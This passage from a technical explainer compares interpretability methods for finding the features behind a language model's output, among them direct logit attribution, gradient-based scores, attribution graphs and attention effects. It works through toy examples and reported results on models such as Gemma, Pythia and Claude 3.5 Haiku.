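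The researchers also wrote four prompts that produced high scores for this head. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". The head's DLA score indicated a substantial contribution to "bottom" over "top". They then replaced the head's input 300 times with unrelated text, and its score hardly changed. Four other high-scoring heads lost much of their scores under the same treatment.

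Janiak and colleagues conclude that the head doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. The replacement test supports a slightly narrower claim, that the head writes towards "bottom" whatever the prompt and so can't explain why the model chose "bottom" for this one. A constant contribution can still affect the logits, and the deletion experiment, not the replacement test, shows that later heads remove most of it. The head has a large direct effect when compared with zero, but almost none when compared with its output on other text.

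The researchers recommend using patching alongside DLA and testing prompts with different correct next tokens, because a constant push tends to cancel out when averaged over such prompts. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that erasure can make DLA results misleading but not how often this happens in larger models.

### Where to cut the ranking

Keeping the top k features is the simplest way to turn a ranking into a shortlist, but there is often no obvious value for k. The long tail of direct effects in Chinchilla had no clear break, and the 80% threshold was a choice. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, reports that circuits built with DLA were consistently larger than those found by patching. The DLA circuits contained many unnecessary components, and the study found no clear way to set the cut-off.

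A larger k reduces the risk of missing an important feature with a modest score. It can't help with feature C, whose score is exactly zero, because thousands of features with slight accidental alignments would rank above it.

Researchers who want to explain a Yes may also keep only the features that promote Yes. In the toy model, this rule selects only A and omits B, which cancels A, and C, which matters more. Chinchilla's 80% threshold had a similar limitation because the team excluded components with consistently negative effects from the total. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the 200 features that write most strongly towards Yes in Gemma 3 27B had no measurable causal effect. Examining both ends of a ranking at least makes it possible to find pairs like A and B.

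### Comparing successful and failed trials

Other rules select features by when they are active and ignore what they write. A common version compares trials with and without a behaviour and keeps the features whose activations differ most.

An informal experiment tested this rule causally on Gemma 3 4B, a smaller relative of the 27B model. The experimenter injected four concepts at several layers and strengths, and recorded the activations of a sparse autoencoder with 262,144 features at layer 22. There were 1,600 trials. For each feature, the experimenter compared trials in which the model reported the injection with trials in which it missed the injection, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Eleven features, in three clusters, showed large differences. Their automatically generated labels referred to self-monitoring, emotional experience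 and hedging.

The experimenter then injected a concept at layer 20 and set all 11 features to zero at layer 22. The model reported an injection in 75% of 80 trials, against 70% at baseline, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.66). In another 80 trials, the experimenter injected nothing and held the features at their average values from successful trials. False reports fell from 48.9% in ordinary control trials to 35% (p = 0.024), whereas they should have risen if the features were sufficient for a report.

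These results suggest that the 11 features accompany the report without producing it. But the test was small. If the baseline also rests on 80 trials, the figures are compatible with an effect between a fall of about 9 percentage points and a rise of about 19. The real uncertainty is greater, because trials with the same concept aren't independent and there were only four concepts. The intervention also changed the features at only one layer and only at the last token position, so other layers or earlier tokens could have supplied the same information.

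Another problem is that the model claimed to detect an injection in almost half of the trials that had none, so its reports were weak evidence of whether one had occurred. Features that separate its reports from its non-reports may therefore have little to do with detection. The experiment also tests selection by effect size rather than by DLA.

A feature can predict an outcome without affecting it. Suppose that two internal quantities always have the same value on natural text, and that the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone doesn't change the output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Correlations, differences between groups and linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) can't in general determine the effect of an intervention,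 because interventions create combinations of activations that never occur in the observed text. This result doesn't cover DLA, which uses the model's weights as well as its activations.

Guo and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and ranked 39 features with their statistical method. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though the first ablation made a much larger edit to the activations. A shortlist of the top ten would have included the first feature and missed the 23rd. The team chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it does not show how often this happens.

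Their wider comparison covered four models. When an ablation had any effect, probes predicted its sign correctly in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for an estimate from the model's gradients. The team counted a prediction of zero as a miss, and the probes could read only the last token position. Many of the features were never active there, so the probes predicted no effect for them, which helps explain why they scored worse than guessing.

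Combining an activation-based rule with DLA doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in Gemma 3 1B and 4B. They removed features that mainly tracked the prompt's format, the answer letters or other artefacts. They then used DLA to select features that write along the difference between the correct answer and the strongest wrong one, which left 55 features to test.

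At the final token, intervening on a selected feature changed the margin between those two answers by 0.154 logits on average, compared with 0.237 for a random active feature. The random features weren't matched for the size of the intervention, which may explain some of this difference. At the tokens of the question and the options, the selected features had a larger average effect than the random ones, 0.187 logits against 0.146. This is poor evidence for DLA, because features at those positions have no direct path to the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues point out that a feature may be more active when the model is wrong without writing towards either answer.

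Still, activation-based rules often find features that do affect the answer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) identified features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names. Ablating one feature reduced the logit difference by 0.67 on average when the name it responds to was the right answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Ablating 15 together reduced the average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, but the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly, so it can usually get the answer right without these features.

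*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that features that recur when a model learns a task from examples in its prompt contribute causally to its performance. Ablating these features together harmed performance more than ablating equally large sets of features with similar activations. This control is stricter than a comparison with arbitrary features, which may be less active.

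Features chosen by their alignment with a probe show a similar pattern. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), ablating the 16 features closest to a probe's direction changed the model's answer on 6.8% of statements, against 0.7% for random features. Ablating 16 features that were also sensitive by a gradient measure changed 12.1% of answers, and removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1%. Choosing features by probe alignment therefore worked much better than chance, but it missed many of the most influential features.

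### Plausible labels

The labels of the 11 Gemma features fitted the behaviour so well that a researcher could easily have skipped the ablation. Most automatic labels are based on the texts that activate a feature most, so they describe what the feature responds to. A label such as "self-monitoring" can therefore be accurate even if no later layer uses the feature.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared the interpretability of sparse autoencoders with how much selecting features improved steering, which means amplifying features to change a model's output. The rank correlation was about −0.07, so there was practically no relationship. This is indirect evidence about individual feature labels, because the study compared whole autoencoders.

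*Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that interpretable features have a surprisingly strong effect on predictions when their labels come from a different method than the one used for Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features. With the new labels, steering did as well as a baseline that used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. Labels can therefore help researchers find causal features, but only if the labelling method takes account of what features do.

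### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) focuses on the difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. It defines input features as those that mainly capture a pattern in the text, and output features as those that have a recognisable effect on the tokens the model produces. It also introduces a score for each role.

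Both scores begin with ℓ, the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes most when projected onto the vocabulary. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens, T, that also appear in this list:

S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

The output score tests whether amplifying the feature really makes the listed tokens more likely. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and note the largest activation that any feature has on it. They then add ten times that value to the activation of the feature under test. They take the token in ℓ with the best rank r and probability p, and calculate

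P = (1 − r / |V|) × p

S_out = P(amplified) − P(original)

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score therefore uses a projection like DLA's to make a prediction and an intervention to check it.

Arad and colleagues tested 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. In the last third, this pattern reversed. Both scores were low in the layers between. Few features had high scores for both.

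One feature in layer 8 was active on words like "primary", and its decoder direction also promoted "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. Under strong amplification, the model wrote "school" again and again instead of repeating "primary", apparently because later layers used the feature as information about the current word and predicted what usually follows it. Judging a feature's effect from its decoder direction is especially likely to mislead in the early layers of Gemma models, because the embedding and unembedding share a matrix. By contrast, a feature in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 promoted "hair", and moderate amplification produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

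Filtering features by output score improved steering. Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's listed tokens appeared in each steered text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 without a filter, and between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only features with an output score above 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The filter also helped within the later layers alone, so the improvement did not come only from discarding early features.

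The team then used AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, on Gemma-2-9B. They report a two- to threefold improvement over earlier results for sparse autoencoders. At layer 20, the score was 0.546 with filtering, compared with 0.191 in the earlier work and 0.602 for LoRA. But their own unfiltered features scored 0.293, so filtering less than doubled the score. At layer 31, filtering raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. Each feature in the benchmark belongs to a concept, so filtering out a feature also removes its concept. The filtered averages may therefore cover easier concepts than the figures for other methods.

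A high output score doesn't show that a feature matters in ordinary use. The test adds ten times the largest activation on the prompt, which takes the model far outside its normal range. It shows what a feature can do, but not what the model would do without it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected features by comparing activations and then checked them with the output score. Depending on the model and dictionary, between 75 and all 300 of the features passed the low threshold of 0.01. The overlap between features that respond to a behaviour and features that affect the output can therefore be small in one dictionary and complete in another, at least at this threshold.

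### The case for using DLA

DLA remains attractive because it takes far fewer runs than ablation. Ablating the roughly 6,000 transcoder features active on a typical token of Gemma 3 27B, one at a time and on 100 prompts, would take 600,000 runs. DLA needs 100, and it computes the direct effect exactly if the denominator stays fixed. In Chinchilla, DLA narrowed 5,200 components to 45 that together restored most of the model's performance.

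Direct logit attribution is also most trustworthy in late layers, where fewer components remain to cancel or redirect what a feature writes. Output features, which the method tends to rank highly, are concentrated in these layers. A high score in a late layer is reasonable grounds for hypothesizing that the feature is a cause of the model's output, and the same score halfway through the model is weaker support.

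Features with large DLA scores can also have large effects, although the evidence is mixed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted a method called HalluSAE, which selects features by DLA at the final token and uses them to predict errors. Intervening on these features moved the answer margin by 1.76 logits on average, more than seven times as much as intervening on random features. However, the selected features had a median activation frequency of 58%, compared with about 0.1% for the random ones. Intervening on them was also no better at correcting wrong answers, and it didn't clearly move the margin in the direction that DLA predicted.

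A DLA score is still useful when an ablation contradicts it, because subtracting the score, which is the direct effect, from the measured total effect gives the indirect effect. In the toy model, feature A has an indirect effect of −2.8, which indicates how much cancellation to look for in later layers. Feature C has an indirect effect of +1.5, all of which passes through features that DLA scores separately.

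## Gradient scores and attribution graphs

In the toy model above, DLA ranks feature A first for Yes and gives feature C a score of zero, although C has a larger total effect than A. Gradient scores also include paths through later layers, and they need far fewer runs than ablation. Attribution graphs show which paths carry the effect.

### Two meanings of "first-order"

These scores can be called "first-order" in two senses. DLA is first-order in the paths it counts, because it keeps the direct path and drops every route through a later layer. Once the final denominator is fixed, it needs no further approximation along the direct path. A gradient score counts every path but is first-order in the calculus sense, because it estimates the effect of a finite change, such as switching a feature off, from the slope of the output at the feature's current activation.

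The two scores have nearly the same formula. Let x be the residual stream just after feature i has written to it, and let ∇m be the gradient of the logit difference m with respect to x. One more unit of activation adds d_i to the stream, so the slope for the feature is d_i · ∇m, and

gradient × activation = z_i × (d_i · ∇m)

DLA uses (u_Yes − u_No) / s in place of ∇m. The gradient includes that vector, which is the part due to the direct path, and adds a term for each route through later layers. With s held fixed,

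gradient × activation = DLA + estimated indirect effect

A single backward pass therefore gives an estimate of every feature's indirect effect by subtraction.

The estimate is exact in the toy model, where all features respond to each other linearly. Each unit of A raises the logit difference by 1.5 directly and lowers it by 1.4 through B, so A scores 2 × (1.5 − 1.4) = 0.2. Each unit of C raises the logit difference by 0.5 by removing one unit of D, so C scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Both scores equal the total effects found by ablation.

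Gradient scores can fail when a later feature switches on or off. For example, a later feature j might be active only when its input exceeds 2, and lower the logit difference by 0.5 per unit of activation. The rest of the stream gives j an input of 4, but feature i lowers this to 1, so j is inactive. Ablating i would raise j's activation to 4 and lower the logit difference by 2. But a very small change in i leaves j below its threshold, so the gradient is zero and the score does not capture any of this effect.

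### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used two gradient estimates to search for the features behind a model's answer. The simpler one, attribution patching, extends gradient × activation to any reference value z*:

total effect ≈ (z − z*) × ∂m/∂z, with the slope taken at z

The reference can be zero or the feature's activation on a contrasting prompt. For example, to study how a model chooses between "is" and "are", one can compare "The teacher" with "The teachers". (Marks and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which reverses every sign.)

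Attribution patching scores all the features at once with one backward pass and two forward passes, one for each prompt. If the reference is zero, one forward pass is enough. For 100 prompts, that takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes, whereas ablating the active features of Gemma 3 27B one at a time takes 600,000 runs.

The second estimate, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the reference and the actual activation:

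total effect ≈ (z − z*) × (1/N) Σ_k ∂m/∂z, with the slopes taken at z* + (k/N)(z − z*)

In the example with the switched-off feature, j's input falls from 4 to 1 as feature i rises from zero to its full activation, crossing the threshold two-thirds of the way. The slope is nonzero until that point, so integrated gradients with enough points gives a total effect of about +1. This is only half of the true effect, because j's activation drops abruptly from 2 to zero at the threshold, and averaging slopes misses that drop. With an ordinary ReLU, which has no such drop, the method would recover the whole effect.

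Marks and colleagues used ten points. The method can process features together only if none of them depends on another, so it has to go through a model layer by layer. For the 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B, ten points per layer would take 620 forward and backward passes per prompt, or 62,000 for 100 prompts. That is still much less computation than separate ablations require, but far more than attribution patching does.

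Marks and colleagues checked the estimates against real interventions on 30 prompts in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Attribution patching was generally accurate for sparse autoencoder features and reconstruction errors, but it underestimated the effects of the first MLP and of the residual stream in early layers, where integrated gradients was much more accurate. They report the results as scatter plots, without a summary statistic. Early components have the most layers after them, so a linear estimate of their effects has more chances to go wrong. In a 62-layer model, many more features have many layers after them, and a check on six layers can't show how accurate their scores would be.

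### Sparse feature circuits

A sparse feature circuit is the set of features whose estimated effects exceed a threshold, together with the connections between them. Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. They also included each autoencoder's reconstruction error as a node, so a circuit shows how much of the behaviour the features do not capture. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

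The team tested the method on subject–verb agreement, in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to choose between "does" and "do". They kept the nodes in the circuit, set all others to their average values, and measured faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here "nothing" means every node has its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes also severely disrupted the model. The faithfulness figures leave out the first two layers, where features respond to particular words that might not appear in the test sentences.

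Circuits small enough to read account for less of the model's behavior. For agreement across a relative clause, the team raised the threshold until only 86 nodes remained, and faithfulness fell to 0.21. The circuit still suggested a mechanism with two pathways. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect the start of the relative clause, and the model uses them to move that information to the end of the clause.

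Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change how a classifier generalises. They trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person then inspected the features in its circuit, and the team ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced test data, the classifier's accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its accuracy at predicting gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. In this case, ablating features found with gradient estimates changed the output as a human reader expected.

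### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that neurons look worse than they are because researchers measured them in the wrong place and scored them with a poor estimate. If so, the figure of 1,500 neurons is weaker evidence for learned dictionaries than it seems.

An MLP expands its input into a wide hidden layer, applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit, and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues treat the hidden units as neurons, whereas earlier work often used the coordinates of the final output. The nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which favors storing information in individual units. When they ran the agreement task of Marks and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits of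 output coordinates. With integrated gradients, the hidden-unit circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

The rest of the gap closed when the team changed the score to RelP, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten their integrated gradients needed. RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by a modified gradient. On the backward pass, it treats attention weights, normalisation denominators and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as constants. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If a hidden unit computes g × h, gradient × activation assigns the full product gh to both g and h. Halving the gradient makes the two shares add up to gh.

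About 200 neurons selected by RelP were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. Both tests used the original model, not the simplified one used to compute the gradient. RelP ignores how attention and normalisation respond to a change, so it doesn't approximate the true slope more closely. It still selected better circuits, possibly because gradients in deep models are noisy. An estimate can therefore be useful for choosing a set of components even if it doesn't predict each component's effect accurately.

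Arora and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring the connections between 1,000 selected neurons. One counted only a neuron's direct effect on another, and the other also included effects through intermediate neurons. Selecting connections by direct effect worked better, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections. This makes sense because a score that includes indirect effects counts effects that other connections already represent.

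To see whether neuron circuits are readable, the team asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, in six groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

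These results weaken the claim that circuit tracing needs a learned dictionary. Neurons require no extra training and have no reconstruction error. The evidence on transcoders is less direct, because the agreement tests compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, not transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that both single-layer and cross-layer transcoders did much better than neurons on reconstruction and interpretability. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison only removed neurons with low activations and did not trace the rest with the gradient method used for transcoders. Neurons are also still hard to read. The Texas circuit contains 23 neurons, fewer than a tenth of those with high scores. The team chose them for their descriptions and excluded 12 others by hand.

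### Steering attribution

The scores so far measure how much a feature affects the answer, but not whether an experiment changes the feature. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* measures both, because it studies how a vector injected into the residual stream changes the model's answer. Its steering attribution score multiplies the feature's sensitivity to the injected vector by the answer's sensitivity to the feature.

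Let α be the strength of the injection. Choose a set of features that the signal must pass through on its way to the output, with none of them downstream of another. The paper calls this a complete cut. The autoencoder features of the residual stream at one layer qualify if they cover all token positions and if the reconstruction errors count as well. The transcoder features of one layer don't, because the signal can also travel along the residual stream past the MLP. For a complete cut, the chain rule gives

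dm/dα = Σ_f (∂m/∂z_f) × (∂z_f/∂α) + error term

The contribution of feature f is its steering attribution:

SA_f = (∂m/∂z_f) × (∂z_f/∂α)

The first factor measures how sensitive the output is to the feature, and the second measures how sensitive the feature is to the injection. Using each factor alone would lead to different features being selected, as these three invented examples show.

| Feature | Change in activation per unit of strength | Change in logit difference per unit of activation | Steering attribution |
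|---|---|---|---|
| P | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| R | −10 | −0.05 | +0.5 |

Feature P responds most to the injection, but later layers filter out what it writes. Feature Q has the greatest influence on the answer, but the injection doesn't change it, which can happen if Q is active in a layer before the injection. Only feature R links the injection to the answer. R pushes the model towards No, and the injection weakens R, so the product of these two effects is positive.

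Both sensitivities can change with the strength of the injection, so the paper integrates the score from zero to full strength. Suppose R has an activation of 25 without an injection and loses 10 per unit of strength, reaching zero at a strength of 2.5. At the full strength of 4, R is inactive, and a score calculated there would be zero. Multiplying the score at zero strength by 4 would give 2.0, which is too high. The integral gives 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, which is the effect of removing 25 units of activation that each lower the logit difference by 0.05.

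Within one complete cut, the integrated scores and the error term sum to the change in the answer. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because the same signal passes through each layer and would be counted repeatedly.

### How to build an attribution graph

A single score combines many paths into one number. An attribution graph keeps the steps separate, so a researcher can see which features a signal passes through on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it in six steps:

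1. Replace every MLP with transcoder features.
2. Add back the reconstruction error at each layer and token as a constant vector, so that the substitute model's activations and outputs match the original on this prompt.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. All interactions between features are now linear, except for each feature's own activation threshold.
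4. Draw edges between the nodes, which are the input tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens.
5. Add up each node's influence on the output over all paths.
6. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence.

The edge from feature i to feature j is the activation of i multiplied by a linear weight:

edge(i → j) = z_i × w_ij

The weight w_ij extends the earlier dot product d_i · e_j to every path from feature i to feature j along the residual stream and through frozen attention heads.

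An edge from a feature to an output token includes paths through attention heads, which DLA leaves out. Suppose a feature five tokens before the end has an activation of 4. A head at the last position attends to that token with a weight of 0.5, and the vector it copies has an alignment of 0.6 with the output. If the denominator is 1, the graph has a direct edge of 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 from the feature to the output, although the feature's DLA score is zero. "Direct" here means that the path passes through no other MLP feature. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked an 18-layer model to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and found direct edges from the features for earlier words to the output "DAG".

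The team computes the edges by running one backward pass for each feature or output token that receives them. Their largest transcoder for this model had about 88 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt would need nearly 1,800 backward passes. Training the transcoders takes additional compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with five million features for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

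### A two-step path by hand

The toy model has a two-step path from feature A through feature B to the logit difference. A has an activation of 2, each unit of A adds 1.4 to B, and each unit of B lowers the logit difference by 1. The path therefore contributes

2 × 1.4 × (−1) = −2.8

The direct edge from A to the logit difference is +3.0. The two add up to +0.2, which is A's total effect.

When pruning the graph, Ameisen and colleagues sum the paths differently. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If M is the matrix of these shares, then M² contains the two-step paths, M³ the three-step paths, and so on. Because no path returns to its starting point, the sum is finite:

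influence = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

For the toy model, this calculation ranks A first and C last, whereas ablation shows that C's effect is more than seven times as large as A's. The edges into the logit difference have absolute sizes of 3.0 for A, 2.8 for B, 0 for C and 1.0 for D, so A has a direct share of 3.0/6.8, or 0.44. All of B's input comes from A, so A also receives B's share of 0.41, for a total influence of 0.85. D has a share of 0.15, and C supplies 3 of the 8 units of absolute input to D, so C's influence is only 0.06.

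Absolute values help with pruning because they keep both A and B in the graph, so a researcher can see that the two cancel. But a high influence score means only that a feature takes part in strong paths. Estimating the feature's total effect requires adding the paths with their signs.

Pruning usually reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but the pruned graph explains less. On one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured completeness, or how fully a graph accounts for the inputs to its most important nodes. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

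Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so they can miss cases where one feature has switched another off completely. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "can't answer" features that the model suppresses when it recognises a name. They found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Any study of how an injected vector suppresses a feature needs a similar comparison with a control run.

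### Paths, approximations and costs

Which method to use depends partly on how many features a researcher needs to score. The compute requirements below are for one prompt and exclude training any dictionary.

| Score | Paths it counts | Main approximation | Cost per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | Direct path at the last token | Fixed final denominator | One forward pass |
| Attribution patching | All | One slope stands for the whole change | One or two forward passes, one backward pass |
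| Integrated gradients | All | Slopes at a limited number of points | About N forward and backward passes per layer |
| RelP | All except those that change attention weights or normalisation | Fixed nonlinearities, one slope | One or two forward passes, one backward pass |
| Steering attribution | All paths from the injection through the feature to the output | Slopes at a limited number of strengths | Gradients at several injection strengths |
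| Graph influence | Paths through active features and frozen attention | Transcoders replace MLPs, signs ignored | One backward pass per active feature |
| Ablation | All | None for the chosen reference value | One forward pass per feature or set |

Attribution patching takes little more compute than DLA, so there is rarely a good reason to use DLA alone to find features with indirect effects. DLA still better describes what a feature writes to the output, and a noisy gradient in later layers can't distort it.

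### Tools and extensions

When Ameisen and colleagues published the method in 2025, building an attribution graph required a private research model or a lot of engineering. The open-source library circuit-tracer now builds these graphs for several small open models. CLT-Forge, from Draye and colleagues, trains the cross-layer transcoders that the graphs can use. Researchers have also begun to apply circuit tracing to vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

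Reading an attribution graph is still slow. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed. Arora and colleagues have since developed ADAG, an automated pipeline that traces circuits and describes their parts.

The choice of dictionary also affects how much of an answer a graph can trace back to the input. Ameisen and colleagues measure the share of influence that leads back to input tokens rather than to error nodes, which can't be traced any further. On one prompt, this share was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with single-layer transcoders. If that difference is typical, graphs for Gemma 3 27B, which has only single-layer transcoders, would leave much of an answer unexplained.

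### Checks against the original model

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, which could reach the same output as the original by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore compared their graphs with interventions on the original model.

First, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the output distribution changed. Influence over all paths predicted the size of the change best, followed by direct edges and then by activation alone. This supports counting indirect paths, at least on average, despite the problem with signs in the toy model. The experiment doesn't test DLA, because the direct edges include paths through attention.

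The team then checked whether influence between two features predicted how much ablating the first changed the second. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. The comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graphs predicted the right direction of change. Ameisen and colleagues also point out that, with attention frozen, an intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because both use the same linear weights. The test is informative mainly because it checks whether the effect continues to later features as predicted.

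A third check applied the same disturbance to both models and compared the resulting changes in their internal states. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation denominators are partly responsible. A graph is therefore better evidence for a short path than for one that runs through many layers.

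Experiments on particular graphs were often successful but imprecise. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph showed separate pathways for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the team reversed the activations of the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, which has no obvious explanation. In many of their experiments, setting features to zero had too little effect, so the team had to use negative multiples of the features' normal activations. An intervention that strong can confirm the direction of an effect, but it doesn't show that the feature is necessary at its normal strength.

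In all of these perturbation tests, the team also froze attention in the original model, so the reported agreement doesn't cover any effect a feature has by changing where a head attends.

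## Effects carried by attention

A feature can act through an attention head by changing what the head copies or where it attends. DLA leaves out both effects, and an attribution graph with frozen attention leaves out the second. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) report in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this omission makes attribution graphs useless for many prompts, because the crux of the computation is where the heads attend and why.

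### What a feature can reach from its position

Features at earlier tokens have no direct path to the answer, and they make up most of the active features on a long prompt. On a 200-token prompt, Gemma 3 27B has about 1.2 million active features, counting a feature once for each token where it is active. DLA gives 99.5% of them a score of exactly zero.

A feature at the last token has a direct path to the logits, but it can also act through attention. Heads in later layers compute their queries from the vector at this position, so the feature can change which earlier tokens they attend to. These heads can also attend to the last token itself, and the feature then affects the keys and values they read. During generation, heads at later positions can read those keys and values too, so a feature that contributes nothing to the current answer can still change a word several tokens later.

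| Where the feature is active | Direct path to the current answer | Routes through attention |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier token | None | Keys and values that later tokens read |
| Last token, before the last layer | Yes | Queries at this token, and keys and values that this token and later ones read |
| Last token, in the last MLP | Yes | None |

Features of the last MLP can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model picks at the current position. All other features can also affect later tokens through attention, and DLA scores don't measure that effect. This limitation applies to the scores in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where the role of attention is still unclear.

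### Changing what a head copies

Suppose feature i is active at an earlier position k, and a head at position q attends to that position with weight A_qk. The head multiplies what it reads by its OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V. Dunefsky and colleagues start from a later transcoder feature j at position q and ask how much of its input comes from token k through this head. With x_k as the vector at position k and the normalisation held fixed, the answer is

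A_qk × (W_OVᵀ e_j) · x_k

The vector W_OVᵀ e_j is the later feature's encoder vector carried back through the head. It gives the direction at the earlier token that would activate feature j if the head attended there. Replacing x_k with the part that feature i wrote gives the connection between the two features:

contribution of i to j = A_qk × z_i × (W_OV d_i) · e_j

To find the contribution to the answer instead, one puts (u_Yes − u_No) / s in place of e_j.

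The final product depends only on the model's weights, as it does for two features at the same token. For example, a feature with an activation of 10 and a product of −0.2 contributes −0.6 when the attention weight is 0.3, and −1.8 when it is 0.9. This route remains linear as long as the attention weight is frozen, so halving the activation halves the contribution.

Several heads in a layer can copy the same feature, and a signal can also pass through a chain of heads in successive layers. The number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads in each layer, and at each layer a signal can pass through one of them or none. Over five layers, that makes 33⁵, or about 39 million, routes, not counting the different tokens where the signal could stop on the way. An attribution graph adds the effects along all these routes into a single edge.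 The sum takes little compute, but it doesn't show which heads carried the signal.

### Changing where a head looks

In a hypothetical example, a head at the last position divides its attention between two earlier tokens, X and Y. The head would add 4 to the logit difference if it attended only to X, and nothing if it attended only to Y. Feature B at the last token (unrelated to the B in the earlier toy model) adds 2 to X's attention score, making it equal to Y's. B's decoder direction has no alignment with the answer.

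With only two tokens, the softmax depends on the gap between their scores:

weight on X = 1 / (1 + e^−(score_X − score_Y))

With B active, the gap is 0, the weight on X is 0.50, and the head adds 2.0 logits. Without B, the gap is −2, the weight drops to 0.12, and the head adds 0.48 logits. Ablating B therefore lowers the logit difference by 1.52.

DLA gives B a score of zero because B writes nothing towards the answer. Attribution with frozen attention also gives zero, because it keeps the weight on X at 0.50 whether or not B is present. Gradient × activation detects the effect. At a weight of 0.50, the gradient is 4 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 1 logit per unit of attention score, so B's two units give an attribution of 2.0. This is almost a third too high, because the softmax is steepest when the two tokens have equal weights and flattens as B is removed.

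Now let B add 8 to X's score, so that X leads Y by 8. The weight on X is 0.9997 with B and 0.50 without it, and removing B lowers the logit by 2.0. B's effect is larger than before, but its gradient score falls to about 0.01 because the softmax is saturated. X has nearly all the attention, so a small change in its score makes almost no difference. A researcher who ranked features by gradient score would discard B.

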